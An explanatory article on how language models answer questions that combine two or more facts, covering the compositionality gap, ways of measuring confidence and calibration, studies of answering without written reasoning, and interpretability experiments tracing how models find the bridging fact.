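# Overconfidence of language models on questions that combine familiar facts

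## Composed questions and what it means to know the answer

A large language model picks up many facts while learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and people use such models much as they would an encyclopedia. But many ordinary questions have no single entry to look up, because the answer combines two or more facts. A model may have each fact, combine them wrongly, and state the result as confidently as it would a correct answer. This involves two separate problems. The first is the failure to combine the facts correctly, which researchers have measured in some detail. The second is misplaced confidence. In particular, familiar names in a question may make a model surer of the combined answer than it should be, though the evidence for this is less direct.

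"Who was US president in the year Marie Curie was born?" is a composed question, meaning that answering it requires combining two or more separate facts. The Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie* gives her date of birth as 7 November 1867. The American Presidency Project's *Andrew Johnson* lists Johnson's term as 15 April 1865 to 4 March 1869, so the answer is Andrew Johnson. Each factual lookup is a hop. This is a two-hop question, with one hop from Curie to 1867 and another from 1867 to Johnson. The year 1867 is the bridge, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two hops.

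Most of the research literature calls composed questions "multi-hop". *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of such questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles. One example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader first has to work out that this is Thom Yorke, whom the paper calls the "bridge entity". In the Curie question, the bridge is a year rather than a person, but the reader still has to find it first.

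The example has exactly one right answer because 1867 falls wholly inside Johnson's term, whereas two men held the office in 1865 and in 1869. But a model that wrongly put Curie's birth in 1866 or 1868 would also answer Johnson, so a right answer to a composed question does not prove that both hops were right.

### Sequential and parallel questions

The Curie question is sequential, meaning that the second lookup, for the president in a particular year, needs the year found by the first. Brehme and Jatowt (2026) sort questions this way in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* to test systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. One of their examples has nearly the same form as the Curie question, and asks who was US president when the company that developed Android was founded.

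A parallel question contains every name needed for the lookups, so a model can do them in either order or at the same time. Answering "Was Marie Curie born before Gustave Eiffel completed his tower?" requires two dates, 1867 and 1889, and then a comparison. Other parallel questions involve finding an overlap, such as an actor who appeared in two given films, or doing arithmetic, such as working out Curie's age when the tower was finished. Even when both lookups are correct, a model can combine them incorrectly. Curie was 21 when the tower was finished, but subtracting the years gives 22. Her birthday was in November, and Google Arts & Culture dates Eiffel's flag-raising at the top to 31 March 1889 and the official inauguration to 15 May.

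Errors also affect the two kinds of question differently. Suppose a model swaps two digits and puts Curie's birth in 1876. It will still answer the Eiffel Tower question correctly, since 1876 also comes before 1889, and even random guessing gets a yes/no question right half the time. In the sequential question, the same error produces the wrong president, because Johnson had left office by 1876. Some questions mix the two forms. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) includes "bridge-comparison" questions, in which a model must identify a film's director, find that person's date of birth, and then make a comparison.

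### Answering at once or in written steps

A model can answer a sequential question in two ways. It can write its intermediate reasoning first ("Curie was born in 1867; the president in 1867 was Andrew Johnson"), which researchers call a chain of thought. Or it can give the name straight away, so that any combining of facts has to happen inside the network, in the computation that produces the first word of the answer. This is called latent composition, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) contrasts it with "externalized" reasoning on the same kind of question. A written bridge becomes part of the text that the model reads as it continues, so once it has written "1867", it only has to answer a one-hop question, and a reader can check the year. When the model gives only the name, a reader can't tell from the answer whether it computed 1867 internally or took a shortcut,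 such as a memorised link between "Marie Curie" and "Andrew Johnson" that skips the bridge.

### Recognising, knowing, combining and judging

Saying that a model "knows the answer" to the Curie question can mean that it recognises the names, knows each fact, can combine the facts, or correctly judges whether it can combine them. A model can do each of these without doing the next.

Recognition is the least demanding kind of knowledge. A model can write a fluent page on Curie's work on radioactivity and her two Nobel Prizes and still give the wrong year of birth. Familiarity is how readily a model recognises a name or topic. Researchers can rarely inspect the training data to see how often a name occurred there, so they estimate familiarity from public text. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measures an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages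 that link to it, and separately counts the Wikipedia documents in which two entities appear together. Two popular entities may rarely appear together, as with Curie and Johnson, whom few writers have had any reason to mention in the same document.

The usual test of whether a model knows a fact is to ask for it and see whether the answer is right, but *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that one correct answer does not guarantee full knowledge. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City". The paper proposes a stricter definition, under which a model fully knows the answer to a question if it scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased. For the second hop of the Curie question, "Andrew Johnson" and "President Andrew Johnson" should both score above "Abraham Lincoln". A study that asks about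 each hop once and marks the reply uses a weaker test, so it may count some facts as known that the model does not fully know.

A model may also state both facts correctly but fail to combine them. For example, it may answer that Marie Curie was born in 1867 and that Andrew Johnson was president in 1867, but answer Abraham Lincoln when asked who was president when Curie was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes this problem in function notation. If f gives a person's birth year and g gives the president in a given year, the answer to the composed question is g(f(x)), where x is Marie Curie. A model that can compute f(x), and can compute g when given the year, may still fail to compute g(f(x)). The compositionality gap is the share of composed questions a model gets wrong among those whose component questions, or hops, it answers correctly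 one at a time.

A model's judgment of knowing is its own estimate of whether it can answer a question. Psychologists call the human counterpart a feeling of knowing. A model might correctly answer "Andrew Johnson" every time, yet say that it does not know when a user asks beforehand. The opposite mismatch, in which the model says it knows and then answers incorrectly, is the troublesome one. A model that always fails to combine facts can still judge itself accurately if it always predicts that it will fail.

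The estimate can also be right for a poor reason. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) note that people may report low confidence on a question because it looks difficult, regardless of what they know. They distinguish such rules of thumb from real access to one's own knowledge. One rule they try to rule out is cue familiarity, or judging that one knows the answer because the terms in the question are familiar. This rule may work tolerably well on single facts, since a model has usually read more about famous people. It is less reliable on a composed question, because a model can be familiar with every name in the question and still be unable to combine the facts.

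### Four ways to measure confidence

Confidence, in this field, is a probability of being right. Researchers obtain it in several ways, which do not always agree.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. A prompt requests the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct, and the model might write "Andrew Johnson, 0.9". This is called stated confidence, or "verbalized" confidence in the literature. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that it depends both on whether the model is internally uncertain and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. It also changes with the phrasing of the prompt. Stated confidence still matters because most users see only the generated text.

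A second measure uses the probabilities from which the model produces its text. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gives "Andrew" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Johnson" 0.95 as the next token. The probability of the whole answer is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Multiplication penalises long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here the square root of 0.76, or about 0.87. Ni and colleagues take the plain average, 0.875. Kim and Kang also stress that the result depends on the text before the answer, so the same name can get a different probability after a bare question than after a prompt that asks for a guess and a confidence. If the model is working through a composed question in a chain of thought and has already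 written "1867", the probability of "Andrew Johnson" reflects only the second hop and leaves out any doubt about the year.

A researcher can estimate a model's confidence without reading token probabilities by asking it the same question, say, ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counting how often the same answer comes back. If the model answers Johnson eight times and Lincoln twice, the estimated confidence in Johnson is 0.8. Different wordings of one answer should count together, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method, semantic entropy, that groups samples by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Using natural logarithms, ten identical answers score 0, the eight-to-two split scores about 0.50 and an even split between two answers about 0.69. Agreement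 does not reveal a settled mistake, because a model that is consistently wrong about Curie's birth will name the same wrong president all ten times.

The remaining measure is the model's judgment, before answering, of whether it knows the answer. Park and colleagues ask a model the factual question in one conversation and ask in a separate one whether it knows the answer. Because the second conversation contains no answer, the model cannot endorse something it has just written. The model replies yes or no, and a graded score can be calculated by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an earlier version, which trains a model to predict the probability "that I know", either in words or through an extra output attached to the network's internal states. Of the four measures, this one seems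 the most likely to be influenced by familiarity, since the model has only the question to go on, while the other three concern an answer it has produced.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, however a researcher measures it, and how often the model is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the standard definition, under which a fraction p of the answers that a calibrated model gives with confidence p are correct. A model is overconfident on a set of questions when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

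Suppose four imaginary models each answer ten composed questions, and each gets six right.

| Model | Confidence given | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 4 of 5, then 2 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 on five, 0.3 on five | 3 of 5, then 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

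Model A is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for all ten answers, so it doesn't help a user find the four wrong ones. Model C is also calibrated, and its confidence is useful because a user who checks only the answers at 0.4 will catch three of the four mistakes. Model D is overconfident on half of its answers and underconfident on the other half, so its average overconfidence is zero even though it is poorly calibrated.

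The last column gives the expected calibration error, which includes errors that cancel out in the simple average. It is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For model D that is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.6| = 0.3. AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, model C scores about 0.71 and the other three score 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC cannot detect overconfidence. If model C added 0.15 to every confidence it gave, it would become overconfident by 15 points, but its AUROC would stay the same.

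Ten questions can illustrate overconfidence but are too few to support a finding. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 0.9 every time would get eight or fewer right about one time in four by chance, so a ten-point gap on such a small set is very weak evidence. A single confident mistake is not overconfidence in this sense either, though some papers use the word that way, because a calibrated model at 0.9 should be wrong one time in ten.

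Overconfidence also depends on which questions are in the set. A model might assign 0.9 confidence to every single-hop question and get nine in ten right, then assign the same confidence to composed questions that combine those facts and get six in ten right. It would be well calibrated on the single-hop questions but badly overconfident on the composed ones, and a test that pooled both kinds would obscure the difference.

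## How often models know both facts and still miss the combination

The compositionality gap, which leaves out every question on which a model missed a hop, is a simple fraction:

gap = W ÷ B

B is the number of composed questions for which the model gets both hops right, and W is the number of those it still answers incorrectly. Suppose a model answers 100 composed questions and, in separate prompts, their 200 hops.

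| Hops the model gets right separately | Composed questions | Composed answer right | Composed answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| One | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All questions | 100 | 35 | 65 |

The gap is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The overall error rate is higher, at 65%, because it includes questions on which the model lacked a fact. The five right answers with a missing hop are possible because a slightly wrong birth year can still lead to the right president, and a model can also guess.

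If this model were certain of its answer whenever it knew both facts, it would be overconfident by 40 percentage points on those 50 questions. But the gap measures only how often the model is wrong, so a model with a gap of 40% might be sure of all its wrong answers or doubt all of them.

The gap can also widen as models improve. Suppose a larger model knows both hops for 80 of the 100 questions and combines them correctly for 44. It gives more right answers than the smaller model, but its gap is 36 ÷ 80, or 45%, perhaps because the extra facts it has learned are obscure and harder to use. A fair comparison therefore needs questions for which both models know both hops.

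### The gap in larger models and reasoning models

Ofir Press and colleagues named the gap in 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick report that Press's team tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and that the models consistently failed on questions even when they could answer each hop separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick then measured the gap in newer models. They showed each model ten solved examples followed by a new item, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected one exactly. They compared models on the pooled results of four tasks with 100 examples each. In the table below, parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

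| Smaller or non-reasoning model | Gap | Larger or reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% | Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |

The gap shrinks as models get larger, but by less and less, and it did not shrink at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini write out a chain of thought before they answer, for which they were allowed up to 2,000 tokens here. The gap drops much more from GPT-4o to o4-mini than from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, but it's hard to say why. OpenAI has not published how it built o4-mini, and the two OpenAI models may also have had access to outside tools.

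Only two of the four tasks involve facts about the world. In one, the model must name the capital of the country where a park lies, and in the other, the birth year of a book's author. Of the remaining two, one is to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, and the other is to add 100 to a number and double the result. So 49% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o fails on questions like the one about Curie.

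The failure rate depends heavily on the task. On a wider set of 18 tasks, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations whose parts it could solve. Across those tasks, how often the model solved all the parts did not correlate with how often it also solved the combination.

### Checking that a model reliably knows each fact

One correct answer about a fact is weak evidence that a model knows it. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts under 80% of possible wordings, and that its successes on different wordings are independent. Even after it answers both single-fact questions correctly, it will recall both facts from the new wording of the combined question only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses, a researcher would measure a gap of about 36% even if the model perfectly combined every pair of facts it recalled.

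Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to remove this error with a procedure they call a double gate, which works as follows for a question such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first.

1. The researchers list the facts that the question needs, here that the telephone dates from 1876 and powered flight from 1903.
2. They ask the model for each fact in several paraphrases. The question stays in the test only if the model answers every paraphrase of every fact correctly.
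3. They ask each sub-question on its own, in the form in which the composed question uses it. The model must get all of these right too.
4. They ask the composed question. The share of wrong answers among the surviving questions is the "residual composition failure" rate.

This is the compositionality gap with a stricter condition for including a question. The researchers measured it in open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to grade the answers.

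The simplest questions have a depth of two, meaning they need two facts. Each asks for the order of two events more than fifty years apart, which should be trivial for a model that knows both dates. Among the questions that passed both checks, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 (12%), and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19 (47%), about the rate expected from guessing. Yet the three models were almost equally reliable on the individual facts, with 88% to 90% of their answers consistent and correct.

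With so few questions, only the largest of these differences means much. A model with a true failure rate of 12% would answer all 17 questions correctly about one time in nine, so the results do not show whether Qwen3 fails less often than Qwen2.5. The difference between no failures in 17 questions and nine in 19 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 47% figure is imprecise. The same researchers also built a set of 360 short questions from 113 facts that Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and a third model, Mistral-7B, all knew reliably. DeepHermes failed on 16% of these questions, Qwen2.5 on 11%, and Qwen3 again on none. However, in a pilot that mixed scientific and historical facts, Qwen3 failed on 21 of the 100 questions that passed the checks.

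Models failed much more often on questions that combined more facts. Qwen2.5 failed on 70% of questions that needed four facts and 81% of those that needed eight. Some of that increase comes from the form of the questions, since a model that guesses will order two events correctly half the time but four events only once in 24 tries. The form matters even when the number of facts is fixed. Among questions that needed four facts, Qwen3 failed on 93% of those that asked it to put events in order but 38% of those that asked which events came after a given one.

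Unreliable knowledge inflates the usual measure of the gap, but it accounts for a small part of the failures in these models. The paraphrase check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that would have passed on single right answers alone, which lowered the overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

Marking errors also inflate the published failure rates, so the true rates are probably lower. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the 360-question set and the pilot, and judged that 70 were due to format or scoring problems and that the model's reasoning in them was largely sound. One of the researchers also marked 225 answers by hand, from a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. Gemini had accepted only 56% of the answers that the researcher accepted.

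In 27 of the 251 cases, the model answered every part correctly but replied that it had insufficient evidence, as the prompt had told it to do if it was uncertain. A study can count such replies as failures to combine the facts, but not as overconfidence.

The best evidence that combining facts is a separate ability from knowing them comes from an experiment on a single model. Yu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 in different ways on the same questions, which needed two or four facts. Reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers cut one copy's failure rate on four-fact questions from 70% to 24%, while its reliability on individual facts barely changed. Another copy learned to imitate written chains of reasoning, and its failure rate rose slightly, to 77%. The gain from reinforcement learning faded on questions longer than those in training. On eight-fact questions,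 the failure rate fell only from 81% to 74%.

### Right answers that skip the bridge

Stricter checks on whether a model knows each fact help avoid underestimating its ability to combine them. Tests can also overestimate that ability when a model reaches the right answer through a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But a model may have read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it links them without using her birth year. It may also ignore Johansson and name the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

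Researchers can rule out shortcuts by training models on invented facts that could not have appeared together in any earlier text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports doing this with models including GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The failure may therefore have more to do with how the models learned the invented facts than with a general inability to combine facts, which makes the result hard to apply to ordinary questions.

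Yang and colleagues kept real facts and filtered the questions instead. They started from pairs of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and chose types of question where both facts were likely to be well known but unlikely to be combined in ordinary writing. They left out questions whose bridge was obvious from the name, such as the country of the University of Washington. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and removed every question whose starting name and answer appeared in the same document. The remaining 7,232 questions form a dataset called SOCRATES.

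As a further check during testing, the researchers removed the person or place from each question and asked, for example, which country hosted the Games "in the year the person was born". If a model answered both the full question and this stripped version correctly, they excluded the question for that model, since it might have guessed. They also excluded replies in which the model wrote down the bridge or listed several possible answers. They report the share of composed questions a model gets right among those whose hops it knows, which is one minus the compositionality gap.

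Of the 41 models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the facts correctly most often, but they scored only 7.6% and 8.4% over the whole dataset. Scores depended heavily on what linked the two facts. When the link was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, GPT-4o got 84.5% right and Claude 82.6%. When the link was a year, they got only 5.7% and 6.7% right.

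The overall scores are low because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge. Most of these ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, so the figures above 80% come from a small and rather uniform set, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. The Curie question belongs to the difficult group.

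The document search covered a single public training collection and found the first name and the answer together in at least one document for 85% of Press's 8,693 questions about celebrities. Among those asking who was US president in the year a celebrity was born, the same form as the Curie question, it found both for 697 out of 708. This doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because a long list of historical figures might contain both names without connecting them. But models scored about three times as high on average on a comparison set with the same mix of question types as SOCRATES and none of the filters, so it seems likely that earlier tests gave models credit for combinations they had not made.

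The filters may also make models look somewhat worse than they are. They remove right answers that the model could have guessed but keep the wrong ones, and some of the removed answers may have come from real combining. Models do seem to do some latent composition. The training text of the small model OLMo 7B is public, so the researchers could confirm that the first name and the answer never occurred in the same training sequence. Of 110 questions whose hops the model learned at some point, it later answered about a dozen correctly as a whole.

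### When models write out the steps

The low scores on SOCRATES come from models that had to answer immediately. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-4o write a chain of thought, its score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. Its score also depended much less on whether the bridge was a country or a year, and there were almost no questions that models answered correctly without reasoning but missed with it. GPT-4o therefore had nearly all the facts it needed but could not reliably combine them without writing out its reasoning.

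Reasoning had a smaller, though still large, effect in the harder tests that Yu and colleagues ran. Their ordinary prompt already asked for one to four sentences of reasoning, so the failure rates of 70% and more come from models that could reason a little. The researchers then turned on Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, which allowed up to 16,000 tokens before the answer. This corrected 23 of the 32 failures that they could compare directly. Without this mode, the failure rate rose from 57% with four facts to 92% with eight, but with it the rate stayed between 19% and 29%.

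Long reasoning helped more with some questions than others. Qwen3's failure rate on putting events in order fell to 4%, but it remained at 53% for questions about which events came after a given one. The model's share of correct answers on single facts also fell, from 88% to 82%. When the researchers prompted Qwen2.5 to reason at length, its overall failure rate fell to 43%, but its reliability on single facts dropped by ten points.

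Writing out a chain of thought removes most failures to combine two facts and many failures to combine more than two. The difficult case is when a model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

### Answering at once in newer models

The models in SOCRATES date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (January 2026) required models to answer immediately and counted a reply as wrong if any other text came before the answer.

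Greenblatt's questions chain facts through numbers. One step might produce a person's age at death, and the next might use that number to pick out a chemical element or the winner of a prize in a particular year. These combinations are so arbitrary that a model is unlikely to have read them anywhere. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time. He avoided steps that seem to require a separate lookup but may not. For example, he notes that the phrase "17th US president" appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model can treat it almost as another name for him.

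Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. These figures are accuracy rates, not compositionality gaps, because they include any questions on which a model lacked a fact. Greenblatt tested the single hops separately for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of them correctly. With reasoning switched on, it also got 96.8% of the composed questions right. Missing facts can therefore explain very few of its errors when it answers without reasoning, but they may explain more of GPT-4's.

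The best results depended on filler tokens. After the question, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the answer. A network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so the extra tokens give it more computation before it answers.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
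| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Some of the failures therefore come from too little computation before the answer. A user who types a short question and gets a one-word reply will see results closer to the lower figures.

Models did better at combining two facts when neither fact depended on the other. Greenblatt asked for sums such as an element's atomic number plus someone's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 86% of the two-fact sums right and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. When a similar set of questions also required the model to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7% and Gemini to 36%. Both models could usually do the addition, but they struggled to look up another fact using a total they had not written down.

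Even the wrong totals were often close. On six-part sums, where the typical total was close to 300, Gemini came within ten of the right total about 75% of the time. Being close doesn't help in a sequential question, because a number that is off by one leads to a different element and usually a different final answer.

A further test suggests that models have more trouble recalling facts in sequence than following a chain of facts. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of those with four hops. The much smaller Qwen2.5 did badly on a similar test, in which Yu and colleagues gave it the facts for puzzles about fictional relatives, places and quantities. It answered all the parts correctly in 36 cases. They report that it failed on the whole puzzle in 89% of those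 cases, though their figures for the separate kinds of puzzle add up to 28 of 36, or 78%. Unlike the puzzles, Greenblatt's tables can be used by matching text exactly, so the difference in results may be due as much to the tasks as to the models.

How well known the facts are also seems to matter, though not for every model. On questions with facts that Greenblatt considered more prominent, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, which he could not confidently explain. If the result for Opus 4 holds more widely, some extra confidence on familiar material would be justified, because models are right more often there.

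The Gemini figures need more caution than the rest, because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the beginning of the model's reply himself, showing it 20 solved examples, and marking any reply that included reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up could have lowered the scores, but they could also be too high if the service he used to access Gemini sometimes left out reasoning that had taken place. He put the chance of a serious overestimate from this sort of problem at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance scores on four hops support his low estimate, since a model using hidden reasoning should have done well on those too.

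Later models have continued to improve. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested models without chain of thought on more than 30,000 questions from 43 collections, including mathematics, coding and puzzles. They measured each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The time horizon has doubled roughly every year for six years, and passed three minutes with GPT-5.5. The questions test many abilities besides combining facts, but the trend makes it less likely that the gains on two-hop questions come from a quirk of one dataset.

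The most recent evidence on composed questions is an informal comparison from September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. He ran each prompt at least 20 times per model, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens on any run. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

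For one group of prompts, Subramani wrote a long chain of lookups ending in a chemical element, then shortened it by supplying some of the early answers. Astra got the full chain right in 20% of runs, and its accuracy rose to 62%, 70% and 100% as the chain got shorter. Sol went from 0% to 30% over the same versions. Subramani made up many of the questions himself, which makes memorised answers unlikely, but he calls the study unsystematic and did not report how often each model knew the separate facts. He guesses that a person who knew all the facts could answer in under two minutes the factual questions that Astra sometimes missed.

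## How a model combines two facts, and where the combination fails

A model that gets a two-hop question wrong when it answers immediately can usually get it right by writing out the bridge first. It has both facts, so the error must come from how it combines them. Researchers have looked for the cause by examining networks while they answer, and by training models on invented facts to control what the models read. Overall, the evidence suggests that models often recover the bridge and that the second lookup is the weaker step.

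Large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Llama 3 has 32 layers in its 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called a vector, and each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes two kinds of component that make these additions. Attention moves information between token positions, so what the network has computed at "Curie" can reach the end of the question. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately and seem to do much of the factual recall. After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

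Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so layer 20 can use what layer 10 has added, but not the reverse. A model that answers the Curie question immediately therefore has to retrieve the year 1867 in a layer early enough for later layers to find the president.

### From the first name to the answer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced this process with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 prompts from Wikidata and ran them on six open models from the Llama and Pythia families. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any prompt that a model could complete correctly without the song title ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They compared prompts that a model completed correctly with prompts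 that it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own.

The researchers used a technique called Patchscopes to infer what information a vector in the residual stream held, since such vectors can't be read directly. They copied the vector from one position and layer into an unrelated prompt, which listed names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ended with an "x". The copied vector replaced the model's vector for the "x". If the model then described John Lennon, the copied vector presumably held information about him.

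1. In the early layers, the bridge becomes readable at the last token of "Imagine". Patchscopes recovered it there in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information from that position to the last token of the prompt, "is". When the researchers blocked this transfer across seven neighbouring layers, the output often changed.
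3. In the middle and upper layers, the answer becomes readable at the last token. Patchscopes found it there in 71% to 86% of the prompts that models completed correctly.
4. In the upper layers, the MLPs and, to a lesser extent, attention push the answer towards the output.

These percentages are generous, because the researchers pasted each vector into every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted one correct continuation as enough. By that standard, the right answer was also readable in 33% to 65% of the prompts that models got wrong. Some of those answers may have formed only after the pasting, because the pasted vector passes through more layers.

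### When the bridge comes too late

Biran and colleagues think that many failures begin when the model works out the first fact too late. If it identifies Lennon only halfway through its layers, the remaining layers have to supply his wife's name, and they may not hold that fact. Lower layers may well hold it, since the model can name Lennon's wife when a prompt mentions him directly, but the model can't pass his identity back down to them.

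To test this, the researchers recorded the vector at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The network then had more layers left to work on the partly processed question. This procedure, called back-patching, produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the prompts that models had failed, depending on the model and the position. Chain of thought has a similar effect, because a bridge that the model has written down enters the network again at the first layer.

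However, a prompt counted as repaired if back-patching worked with any pair of a later and an earlier layer, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs. Fixing the pair in advance would repair fewer failures. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions and that chain of thought would probably do far better.

The evidence for the delay itself is weaker. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge could first be read with Patchscopes at the end of the first hop.

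| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

Only the smaller Llama 3 showed a long delay, and in two of the models the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. The researchers also report that in failures, information tended to leave the first position before the bridge was ready. But they used a looser test for failed prompts, counting any change in the output as a sign that they had blocked something important. For successful prompts, the model had to lose the right answer.

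The hypothesis makes two claims: that the bridge arrives late, and that the upper layers are poor at looking up the second fact. Back-patching supports the second claim better than the first. In all four Llama models, it repaired slightly more failures at the last token, where the second lookup takes place, than at the end of the first hop.

### Swapping Texas for California

Reading a bridge out of a vector doesn't prove that the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, uses the bridge when it completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

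The researchers first built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", each of which tends to become active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced how the features influenced one another to produce the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin".

Because the replacement model is only an approximation, the researchers checked the result by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features identified from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model was using its representation of the state to find the capital.

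The tracing also revealed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. A model may therefore use both a shortcut and the combined facts to produce a single answer.

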